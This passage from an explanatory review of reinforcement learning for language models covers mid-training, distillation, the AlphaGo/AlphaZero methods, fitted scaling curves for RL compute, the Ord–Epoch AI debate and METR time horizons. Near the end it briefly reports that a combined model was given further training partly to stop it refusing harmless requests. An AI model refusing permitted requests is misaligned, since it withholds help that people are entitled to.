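Developers can also add such data in *mid-training*, which is more next-token training on a narrower set of texts after the main pretraining. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports an experiment with Llama models and 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Models trained on two versions of a corpus called MegaMath-Web-Pro improved significantly after reinforcement learning. Models trained on another corpus, Finemath-4plus, improved only marginally, and their responses grew longer until they hit the 4,096-token limit. So the quality of the text matters as well as its subject.

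When Zhang and colleagues held total compute fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning also beat reinforcement learning alone, by 10.8% on their hardest problems. None of these experiments gave the same extra data to one model early and to another late, so they don't show which timing is better.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can add solutions that a model would otherwise almost never write, as Yue and colleagues' distilled model showed. The variety of those solutions seems to matter a lot. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their models on either one solution per problem or about 23. With one solution, fine-tuning did worse than GRPO on GSM8K at pass@1 and about as well at pass@8 and pass@32. With 23, fine-tuning beat GRPO at pass@8 and pass@32. Adding GRPO after fine-tuning on all 23 gave the best pass@1 but lowered pass@8 and pass@32.

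Fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while GRPO left them almost unchanged. To get the benefits of both methods, Bansal and colleagues computed a GRPO update and a fine-tuning update at each step and applied their average. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, and it preserved the scores outside mathematics. Pass@1 was lower than with either method alone, so this approach suits a developer who wants the model to solve more tasks at least some of the time before a later round of reinforcement learning.

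Chen and colleagues propose changing distillation to improve coverage. Their algorithm adds up the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities over each response, and ignores the rest of the response once the total reaches log N. This keeps a few long, badly matched responses from dominating the updates. They prove that the method improves coverage in a simplified type of model.

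### Training the next model on verified answers

A laboratory can also use reinforcement learning to produce training data for its next model. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, collecting 20 correct solutions takes about 20,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 50%, collecting them takes about 40. A checker can discard the incorrect solutions, and the next model can learn from the rest before its own reinforcement learning. It would then start reinforcement learning with a usable success rate on that task, so this stage of training could focus on tasks that the previous model rarely solved.

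Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning stage is a small version of this. A 200-million-parameter model proposed continuations of each puzzle, and a verifier such as the chess program Stockfish picked the best as the answer to learn. Models of all sizes then trained on the proposals and the chosen answer. For the 200- and 680-million-parameter models, this gave a higher pass@16 than training on the solutions alone, especially on hard puzzles. Pass@1 was lower, partly because the models also had to predict the opponent's replies.

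Shen and colleagues compared training with and without written-out search. They didn't compare checked answers with unchecked ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of verification. It also covers only one generation of models. Over several generations, mistakes that get past the checker could accumulate, and variety could shrink because reinforcement learning tends to reduce the number of strategies a model uses. Fine-tuning on 23 solutions per problem did much better than fine-tuning on one, so a laboratory would probably do well to collect solutions from the base model and several stages of training, even though the fully trained model produces correct ones with the least compute.

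## Why did game-playing systems surpass the policies they started from?

In 2016 and 2017, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to build board-game programs that played far better than their starting policies, even when those policies played at random. Yue and colleagues contrast these programs, which kept improving without an obvious limit, with language models that stay close to their base model. The programs had several things that language models usually lack, but only some of these have been shown to matter.

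### From human games to random play

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how its developers began by training a neural network to imitate strong human players. After training on about 30 million positions from their games, the network could pick the human's move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen.

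The team then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and each update made its moves more probable if it had won the game and less probable if it had lost. This stage closely resembles RLVR, because the network made a complete attempt without search and was scored at the end. A separate *value network* learned to estimate who would win from a given position. In matches, AlphaGo combined the networks with *tree search*, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

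Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero did not train on human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play and gave it little more than the rules. It surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network played better at first and predicted professional moves more accurately, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day.

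AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it surpassed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

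The table gives the Go programs' Elo ratings. A lead of 200 points means winning about three-quarters of games, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo's imitation network, no search | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, many machines (the version that beat Fan Hui) | 3,140 |
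| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (began from human games) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |

The ratings come from two tournaments, but the version that beat Fan Hui played in both and received almost the same rating (3,140 and 3,144). After training, AlphaGo Zero's network played nearly as well without looking ahead at all as that version did while searching on 176 graphics processors, so training had given the network much of the strength that otherwise required search.

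AlphaGo Zero's network had not learned everything that search added. With search, the system was rated 2,130 points higher than the network alone, which implies that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Ratings this far apart are only a rough guide, though. In the 2016 tournament, the imitation network's rating implied that it would win 78% of games against the Go program Pachi, but it won 55%.

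### How search improves a policy

AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating the following loop:

1. For the current position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chance of winning.
2. The search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows the most promising moves through the tree of positions explored so far. A move's score is the average value of the positions it has led to, plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the network's probability for the move and shrinks with each visit.
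3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for every move on the way there.
4. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.
5. The network trains to match these visit shares at every position and to predict who won the game.
6. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the network prefers move A, but move B leads to better positions. With 800 simulations, a bonus of probability × √800 / (1 + visits), and values that stay fixed during the search, the visits divide as follows.

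| Move | Network's probability | Value found by the search | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| B | 30% | 55% | 79% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 2% |

Training moves the network towards the shares in the last column, so B becomes its first choice. If the network learned those shares exactly, a second search would give B about 95% of the visits. In a real game, the search would also spend more of its simulations on the positions after B, so it could find improvements in later moves.

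Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed a similar loop, *expert iteration*, in their 2017 paper *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow search acts as the expert, and a fast network acts as the apprentice that learns to imitate it. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

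Training a language model on its own best-of-n responses is also expert iteration, but the expert is weaker because best-of-n can only choose among complete responses that the model wrote unaided. If a solution has ten steps and the model finds each one 10% of the time, a complete solution appears about once in ten billion attempts. A search that could judge each step correctly as it went would need about 100 tries at individual steps.

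The search therefore depends on judging unfinished work. AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as playing a position out many times with the reinforcement-learned network, and used 15,000 times less computation. A checker that marks only the final answer can't judge a half-written proof.

Learning from the search also avoids the slow start of ordinary policy gradients. In the one-task toy model, imitating an expert that always finds the right move raises a low success rate as quickly as MaxRL does with very large groups. But MaxRL still needs a success in the group, while the search can look for one. Neither method makes the rise from 50% to 99.9% much faster.

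The expert was also still ahead at the end of training, so the network always had something left to learn. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) cites similar evidence from other researchers, who trained policies with AlphaZero on Hex, Connect Four and Pentago. Within a range of ratings, each doubling of training compute multiplied the odds of winning by the same factor.

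### A stronger player that made a worse guide

The 2016 version of AlphaGo is an early example of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in language models. Without search, its reinforcement-learned network won more than 80% of games against the imitation network it started from, a gain of at least 240 Elo points. But when Silver and colleagues used each network to suggest moves within AlphaGo's search, the weaker imitation network worked better. They suggest this was because humans choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning aims for the single best one.

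This matters because the bonus in the search gives moves that look equally good visits roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities. In a search with 1,600 simulations, a move with a probability of 5% would get about 80 visits. If training cut that probability to 0.1%, the move would get one or two, which may be too few to reveal that it wins. The search gives the policy many tries, so a policy that has dropped useful alternatives can do worse in it, just as a language model can have a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@k.

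A stronger network can also do worse in a search because it is slower. Silver and colleagues averaged a larger imitation network's output over eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, this raised the network's win rate against the standard network from 67% to 69%, but with search, it lowered AlphaGo's win rate using the larger network from 55% to 5%. Each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 7, so the search could look at far fewer positions. Speed can't explain the difference between the reinforcement-learned network and the imitation network, because they had the same structure. The paper doesn't report how varied each network's moves were or how much the choice of network affected playing strength, so the diversity explanation remains a plausible guess.

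Reinforcement learning still helped AlphaGo judge who was winning. The reinforcement-learned network was a stronger player than the imitation network, though less useful for suggesting moves to the search. A value network trained on its games worked better in the search than one based on the imitation network.

AlphaGo Zero used the same network for both jobs and had safeguards against narrowing. During self-play, it made random noise a quarter of each move's probability at the start of each search, so the search could try any legal move and still reject bad ones. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most visited one.

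### Which differences from language models matter?

Yue and colleagues suggest that language has too many possible responses for reinforcement learning to explore. Go, with about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, has roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, and chess has about 10¹²³. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses of 1,000 tokens.

Pretraining rules out most possible responses. Xu and colleagues measured an entropy of about 0.25 per token in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning. If that is typical, there are only about 10¹⁰⁹ likely 1,000-token responses, fewer than the possible games of chess. The real difficulty may be that good solutions lie outside this smaller set.

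The number of possible positions in a board game alone predicts little about how much training a system needs to surpass strong existing programs. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess about 10⁴⁷, yet AlphaZero needed 110,000 training steps to pass the leading shogi program and 300,000 to pass Stockfish at chess. This is weak evidence, because the shogi program may have been easier to beat than Stockfish.

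The best test comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained chess language models with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and used a checker that graded every move exactly. Reinforcement learning still barely changed pass@16 in the larger models, so a small action space is not enough to reproduce AlphaZero's results, even in chess. Unlike AlphaZero, these models had no outside search to correct their choices during training.

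**Search at every move** is the explanation with the strongest support. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning stage, which didn't use search, is the closest thing in Go to RLVR. It gained a few hundred Elo points but made the network worse at guiding search. AlphaGo Zero, which used search during training, went from random play to well above the best human players. This isn't a controlled comparison, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and trained for longer. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning stage lasted one day and used 1.28 million games, compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's first three days and 29 million in the later 40-day run.

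Search also adds a lot of exploration. At around 150 moves per game, those 4.9 million games required about a trillion simulations. Search gives the network a target for every move, even in a lost game, whereas GRPO assigns a single reward to a response of thousands of tokens.

A player facing its own copy wins about half its games at every stage of training, and in the toy model learning is fastest on tasks with a 50% success rate. This also explains how learning could start from random play. A random player almost never beats a strong one, but it wins about half its games against another random player, so even the first game provides a useful signal. By contrast, a language model with random parameters would practically never write a correct proof, however long it trained.

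In AlphaGo Zero, the result of each game trains the value estimate, while the search results train the choice of moves. If one side always won, the value estimate would have little to learn from. The papers don't compare opponents of different strengths, so the argument for equal opponents is mainly theoretical. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, which a new one could replace only by winning more than 55% of a 400-game test. This test turned out to be unnecessary, since AlphaZero always used the latest network and still reached a higher level than the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

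The rules of Go determine the winner without error and let the program compute the exact position that follows any move, which the search needs to do thousands of times per turn. Unit tests can judge finished code almost as reliably, but trained coding models still lose their lead over the models they started from when both get many attempts. Exact scoring of the final result therefore doesn't seem to be enough. None of these Go experiments removed the exact rules, so they don't show how much error a search can tolerate.

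**A strong starting policy.** Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining both helps and limits a language model. It makes the first correct answers possible, but output unlike what the model usually writes is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward, so training favours what the model already does. They don't test this explanation.

Go offers some evidence that starting from human games can limit a system. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences previously unknown to human players, and it beat AlphaGo Master, which unlike Zero started from human games, by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-built features and quick simulated games that Zero didn't, so starting from human games may not be why it lost.

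Master is also the best evidence against the stronger version of the explanation, that a human starting policy keeps a program near human play. It used the same training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started by imitating human games, and it beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. Starting from human play may have lowered its rating by a few hundred Elo points. If pretraining limits language models much more than that, it is probably because they lack something Master had, and search is the obvious candidate.

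### Bringing these conditions to language models

Researchers have tried to supply some of the missing conditions, usually one or two at a time.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), language models learned by playing simple two-player games, such as tic-tac-toe and a three-card version of poker, against copies of themselves. The games had exact rules, and the opponents improved as the models did. Scores on mathematics benchmarks rose although the training contained no mathematics problems. These gains are in average accuracy, so they could come from better use of reasoning habits that the base models already had.

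*Absolute Zero* (2025) replaced the opponent with a source of tasks. One model wrote small programming puzzles and then tried to solve them, for example by predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. Running the code checked the answer. For writing each puzzle, the model earned 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or nothing if it never succeeded. A puzzle it solved one time in eight earned 0.875, and one it solved half the time earned 0.5. This reward pushes the model towards puzzles it rarely solves, which is good for coverage, but it learns more slowly from them than from puzzles it solves half the time. The trained models scored higher than their starting models on mathematics and code benchmarks, again on average accuracy.

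Neither method used tree search, and both drew their tasks or games from a narrow range. A model that writes its own tasks may leave out the kinds it most needs to practise. This problem hardly arises in Go, because every position that matters can come up in a game.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is much more like AlphaZero. It uses a neural network to guide a search for each next step of a proof written in Lean. The rules are exact because Lean checks every step, and Lean also shows the search what remains to be proved. The network learned from proofs that the search found while working on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

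At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get. While working on a problem, the system kept training on variations of it. Some variations will be easier than the original, so this is another way to find tasks the system succeeds at often enough to learn from.

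AlphaProof shows that the AlphaZero method can work on problems that people normally solve in language. Its success doesn't reveal which part of the method was responsible, because it combined search, exact checking and variations of problems that it generated itself. It also started from a pretrained network, which is further evidence that a strong prior doesn't rule out large gains from search. The method is harder to apply to an ordinary software task or a written argument, where nothing like Lean can confirm each step and show exactly what is left to do.

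## Does more reinforcement-learning compute keep paying off?

Language models trained with RLVR usually improve steadily for a while as developers add compute. Researchers disagree about whether the gains then continue or level off. Nearly all the evidence is average success rates on single attempts, which show how quickly models become more reliable but very little about whether they learn to solve tasks they couldn't solve before.

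### Two curves that look alike

Researchers fit two kinds of curve to these training runs. The first comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the average success rate after using an amount C of compute for reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the rate before it. A is the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

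The second curve is a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + b × ln(C / C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 2.3b to the score, and the formula has no ceiling. Shen and colleagues used the same form for the reinforcement learning part of their chess formula.

Plotted against log compute, the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Its slope is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of the total gain achieved so far. That product is 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.16 when q is 20% or 80%. The stretch from 20% to 80% covers a 16-fold increase in compute if the curve's steepness is 1, and a fourfold increase if it is 2. We can't tell from a run that ends inside this stretch whether performance will level off with more compute.

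Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to scores up to step 200 from their two Qwen3-14B runs, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The table uses their fitted coefficients for the mathematics-and-code run's score on AIME 2024, which started at 14.3%.

| Training step | S-curve | Straight line |
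|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| 100 | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| 200 (end of fitted data) | 44.7% | 47.3% |
| 350 | 45.5% | 54.9% |
| 2,000 | 45.8% | 78.5% |

Up to step 200, the straight line and the S-curve stay within about 2.6 points of each other, which is less than one problem is worth on a 30-problem test. By step 350 they are 9 points apart, and the run's later scores were closer to the S-curve. The straight line also can't hold forever, since it would pass 100% at around step 9,700.

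The mathematics-only run followed the straight line more closely, but it had not gone far enough to distinguish a straight line from an S-curve. At step 350, the two fitted curves differ by less than 3 points on each of the five benchmarks, and the S-curve is higher on three of them. On LiveCodeBench, the fitted S-curve has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the data.

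The forecasts were also more accurate on mathematics than on coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues contrast their test with that of Tan, Geng and colleagues (ACL, 2026), who modelled how mathematics scores depend jointly on model size, data and compute, but checked their forecasts only on held-out problems of the kind used in training.

Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from their strategy model, as approximations that hold over a limited range of compute. The derivation assumes a single training problem, so it explains why either curve can fit but doesn't show which one a real run will follow.

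### Why an average can rise in a straight line

The one-task toy model offers a simple explanation for the straight line. Without normalisation, a task that starts at a 10% success rate takes 13 units of training to reach 50%, one that starts at 1% takes 108, one at 0.1% takes 1,013, and one at 0.01% takes about 10,000.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of these four kinds of task. The success rate on each task stays near its starting value for most of the training needed to learn it, then rises quickly. But the benchmark's average rises by roughly 25 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training, until the hardest group has been learned.

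On this view, the ceiling depends on the supply of tasks that the model sometimes solves. Developers could keep gaining from more compute by adding harder tasks within the model's reach, but gains would level off if they trained repeatedly on the same problems. Khatri and colleagues state that their S-curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, which matches the case of repeated training on the same problems.

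### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their study (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). In most experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, after some fine-tuning on written reasoning. Every 100 steps, they measured its average success rate over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection.

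Their best recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods. In the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps, they fitted the S-curve to the first half and it predicted the second half closely. An ordinary power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse when fitted to the same data. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the model was levelling off near 65%.

The table gives the fitted values for four versions of ScaleRL. The last column follows from the formula.

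| Version | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | GPU-hours to reach 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 8,000 |
| Longer responses (32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 36,000 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 40,000 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 16,000 |

Longer responses and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed four to five times as much compute as the standard version to get 90% of the way there. Both changes trailed the standard version early on, so a lab that chose its recipe from short experiments would have picked the standard version despite its lower ceiling. The 3.5-point gain is modest, because three runs of the standard version suggested an error of about 2 points in the ceiling.

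The larger model's 10-point lead is well outside that error. Scout activates about 17 billion parameters for each token, and it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Scout also had a different design and pretraining, so size may not explain the whole difference. The result fits the evidence from chess, where models with better pretraining reached higher success rates after reinforcement learning.

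Other choices are harder to classify. Starting from a basic GRPO-like recipe, Khatri and colleagues found that calculating the model's final token probabilities with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's loss function, which determines how rewards change the model, with either of two newer ones also raised it. Dropping groups of responses that all received the same mark and retiring problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised it too. Generating responses continuously, instead of alternating between generation and training, mainly made the model learn faster.

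They then combined the best choices and removed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. The ceilings all differed by no more than the 2-point error, and the choices mostly affected speed. The precision fix, which had added 9 points in the basic recipe, made little difference.

One likely reason is that training with the basic recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were hitting the length limit. Several of the improvements prevent such breakdowns, so a sound recipe may need only some of them. A low ceiling in a published training run may therefore come from a faulty recipe and be weak evidence of how far reinforcement learning could take the model.

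Even with a good recipe, additional compute produced smaller and smaller gains. According to the fitted curve, the 100,000 GPU-hour run had reached 93% of its total predicted gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at the end. The second 50,000 GPU-hours therefore added at most 3 percentage points to the average success rate.

Gains may rise more gradually with compute in code than in mathematics. When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on both subjects, its fitted steepness was 2.05 on mathematics and 1.09 on code. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain would take about 8.5 times as much compute in mathematics and 56 times as much in code. The code curve rises so gradually that developers could mistake it for a straight line over a very long run.

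### A ceiling on the average

Like any pass@1 figure, a ceiling of 61% doesn't show how reliable the model is on any one problem. Khatri and colleagues retire problems once the model reaches a 90% success rate on them, which speeds up learning by directing compute to problems that still produce mixed results. But the retired problems then get no direct practice, so a recipe that raises average scores efficiently may be poor at raising reliability from 90% to 99% or 99.9%.

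Entropy fell throughout all these runs. It was nearly the same at each step with larger and smaller batches, although the larger batches led to better results on other benchmarks. This is further evidence that entropy alone is a poor guide to how well a training run is going.

### What laboratories disclose

Two companies have published training curves from larger models in 2026, and both describe straight lines against log compute.

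Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, on the training data, pass@1 and pass@16 both grew linearly with the logarithm of training steps, which Meta used to measure compute. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not trained on. Meta concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning.

The rise in pass@16 supports only part of that conclusion. The model became more likely to solve some problems that it had usually failed to solve in 16 attempts, so the gain wasn't limited to problems it already solved most of the time. But pass@16 doesn't measure diversity, since a model that gives the same correct solution every time scores 100%.

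Pass@16 can also rise while coverage at larger k falls. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen3-14B on mathematics raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 51.4% to 67.2%. Pass@256 rose slightly, from 75.9% to 78.9%, but pass@1024 fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. Yue and colleagues' GRPO run lost coverage even on the problems it was trained on. Meta gives no results beyond 16 attempts, so a similar loss could have gone undetected.

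Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any token. The company pretrained it without using text generated by language models, tried to remove such text from its web data, and did not distill from other companies' models. Reinforcement learning began from a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces (other models' written reasoning) and continued for thousands of steps.

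This makes MAI-Thinking-1 a cleaner case than ProRL, whose starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Any long reasoning that MAI-Thinking-1 learned must have come from its own attempts and the human writing in its training data. That writing included a lot of mathematics and code, which Microsoft AI emphasised further in mid-training, so the starting model may already have solved many problems some of the time.

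The curves at the start of the report show pass@1 on AIME 2025, on a hard subset of LiveCodeBench and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each point on the first two curves is an average over three neighbouring versions of the model. The curves don't include the base model's pass@k, so they can't show how much of the gain was sharpening.

The released model solves 97.0% of AIME 2025 problems in one attempt, and pass@k can't be lower than pass@1. Even if the base model could solve every problem with enough attempts, the released model lost at most 3 points of coverage, or about one problem. On a benchmark this close to its maximum score, the dispute over narrowing has little practical importance. It matters more on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, where MAI-Thinking-1 scores 52.8%.

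These final scores also don't come straight from the published training curves. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. According to the news article *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, the company then distilled them into a single model and added another round of reinforcement learning, partly to stop the combined model from refusing harmless requests.

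Both sets of curves are the companies' own measurements. They seem to conflict with Khatri and colleagues' finding that gains level off over a similar number of steps, but the companies trained larger models, probably on more varied tasks, and either difference could delay the leveling off. Neither company's curves rule out a ceiling beyond the measured range.

### Ord's case for poor returns

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that using compute for reinforcement learning brings much smaller returns than the simpler option of letting a trained model think for longer. The compute a model uses to answer is called *inference* compute.

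His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for reinforcement learning and the other for inference. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the spacing indicates that each axis covers a roughly 100-fold increase. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning and from about 20% to 80% with more inference.

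Ord concludes that the reinforcement learning line is half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute.

Ord checks this against a later chart for o3, o1's successor, where accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. He also compares the finished models, for which OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute on o3 as on o1. As his rule predicts, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. A similar comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is less informative, because he has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning compute and assumes it was ten times o3's.

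The 10,000-fold figure is rounded. Taken literally, the scores on the o1 chart imply an increase of about 4,300-fold, and those on the o3 chart about 7,400-fold. OpenAI may also have improved its training methods between o1 and o3. If so, compute alone contributed less than the o3 chart suggests, and the true multiple would be higher.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that this improved models about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute would. By Ord's rule, getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take a million-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

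The early gains nevertheless took little additional compute, because developers began with so little reinforcement learning. The table shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute changes total training compute, counting only pretraining and reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning compute before the increase | Total training compute after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
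| 1% of pretraining | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.8 times as much |
| Equal to pretraining | 5.5 times as much |
| 10 times pretraining | 9.2 times as much |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero was near the top of this table. According to Khatri and colleagues, its reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. A chart from xAI suggested that the two amounts were equal for Grok 4 by July 2025. Ord thought the other leading developers were close behind and that they might be able to afford one more tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute after GPT-5. After that, he expected extra inference to be the main remaining way to improve performance with more compute, and users would pay for that inference on every task.

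### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts in its response, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But it considers the data too limited to support the 10,000 figure, because the slopes come from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes.

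The figure also depends heavily on the slope. A 60-point gain takes 10,000 times as much compute if each tenfold increase adds 15 points, but only 100 times as much if each adds 30.

Small changes in training can change how much a model gains from more compute. Cheng and colleagues' straight-line fits on AIME 2024 have a slope of about 13 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours for the mathematics-only run and 22 points for the run that added 5,000 coding problems. If those lines continued, a 60-point gain would take about 40,000 times as much compute in the first run and 550 times as much in the second. They probably wouldn't continue, since the steeper run is the one that flattened, but the gap shows that the slope from one training recipe is a poor guide to the slope from another.

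Epoch AI makes a similar point using Khatri and colleagues' results, in which ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. It notes that those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. It also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, when it was a small part of the total cost. Better algorithms and more varied tasks, it suggests, have probably improved the returns since. This is plausible, but Epoch AI doesn't give a measurement of the improvement at a leading laboratory.

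Epoch AI argues that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, rather than only making them more reliable. It says these include many of the long software tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Its explanation, which Ord shares, is that training teaches a model to make good use of longer outputs, which hard tasks with many steps require. That fits the argument that more reliable steps make longer tasks possible. Neither essay compares a base model's success over many attempts with a trained model's, so both leave the claim about new tasks untested.

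The other disagreement is about cost. Ord treats the cost of longer thinking as a lasting burden, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold in eight months, but that is still a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that such figures may make smaller distilled models look better than they are, because these models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

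Reinforcement learning can reduce the compute a model uses at inference. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during training. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again as its scores rose further. A curve of accuracy against training compute doesn't show these changes in length, so two models with the same score can use very different numbers of tokens per answer.

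## Are AI agents turning occasional success into reliable success?

If reinforcement learning mainly turns occasional success into reliable success, agents should be closing the gap between what they can do half the time and what they can do 80% of the time. METR's time horizons allow a rough test. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Newer agents also benefit from more pretraining and better software around the model, so the test can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

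### The gap between the two horizons

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives an agent six attempts at each software task, then fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the human completion time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on b, and a steeper curve brings them closer together.

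The table shows METR's figures for four models. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed those for o3 and GPT-5 on a discussion forum.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 |

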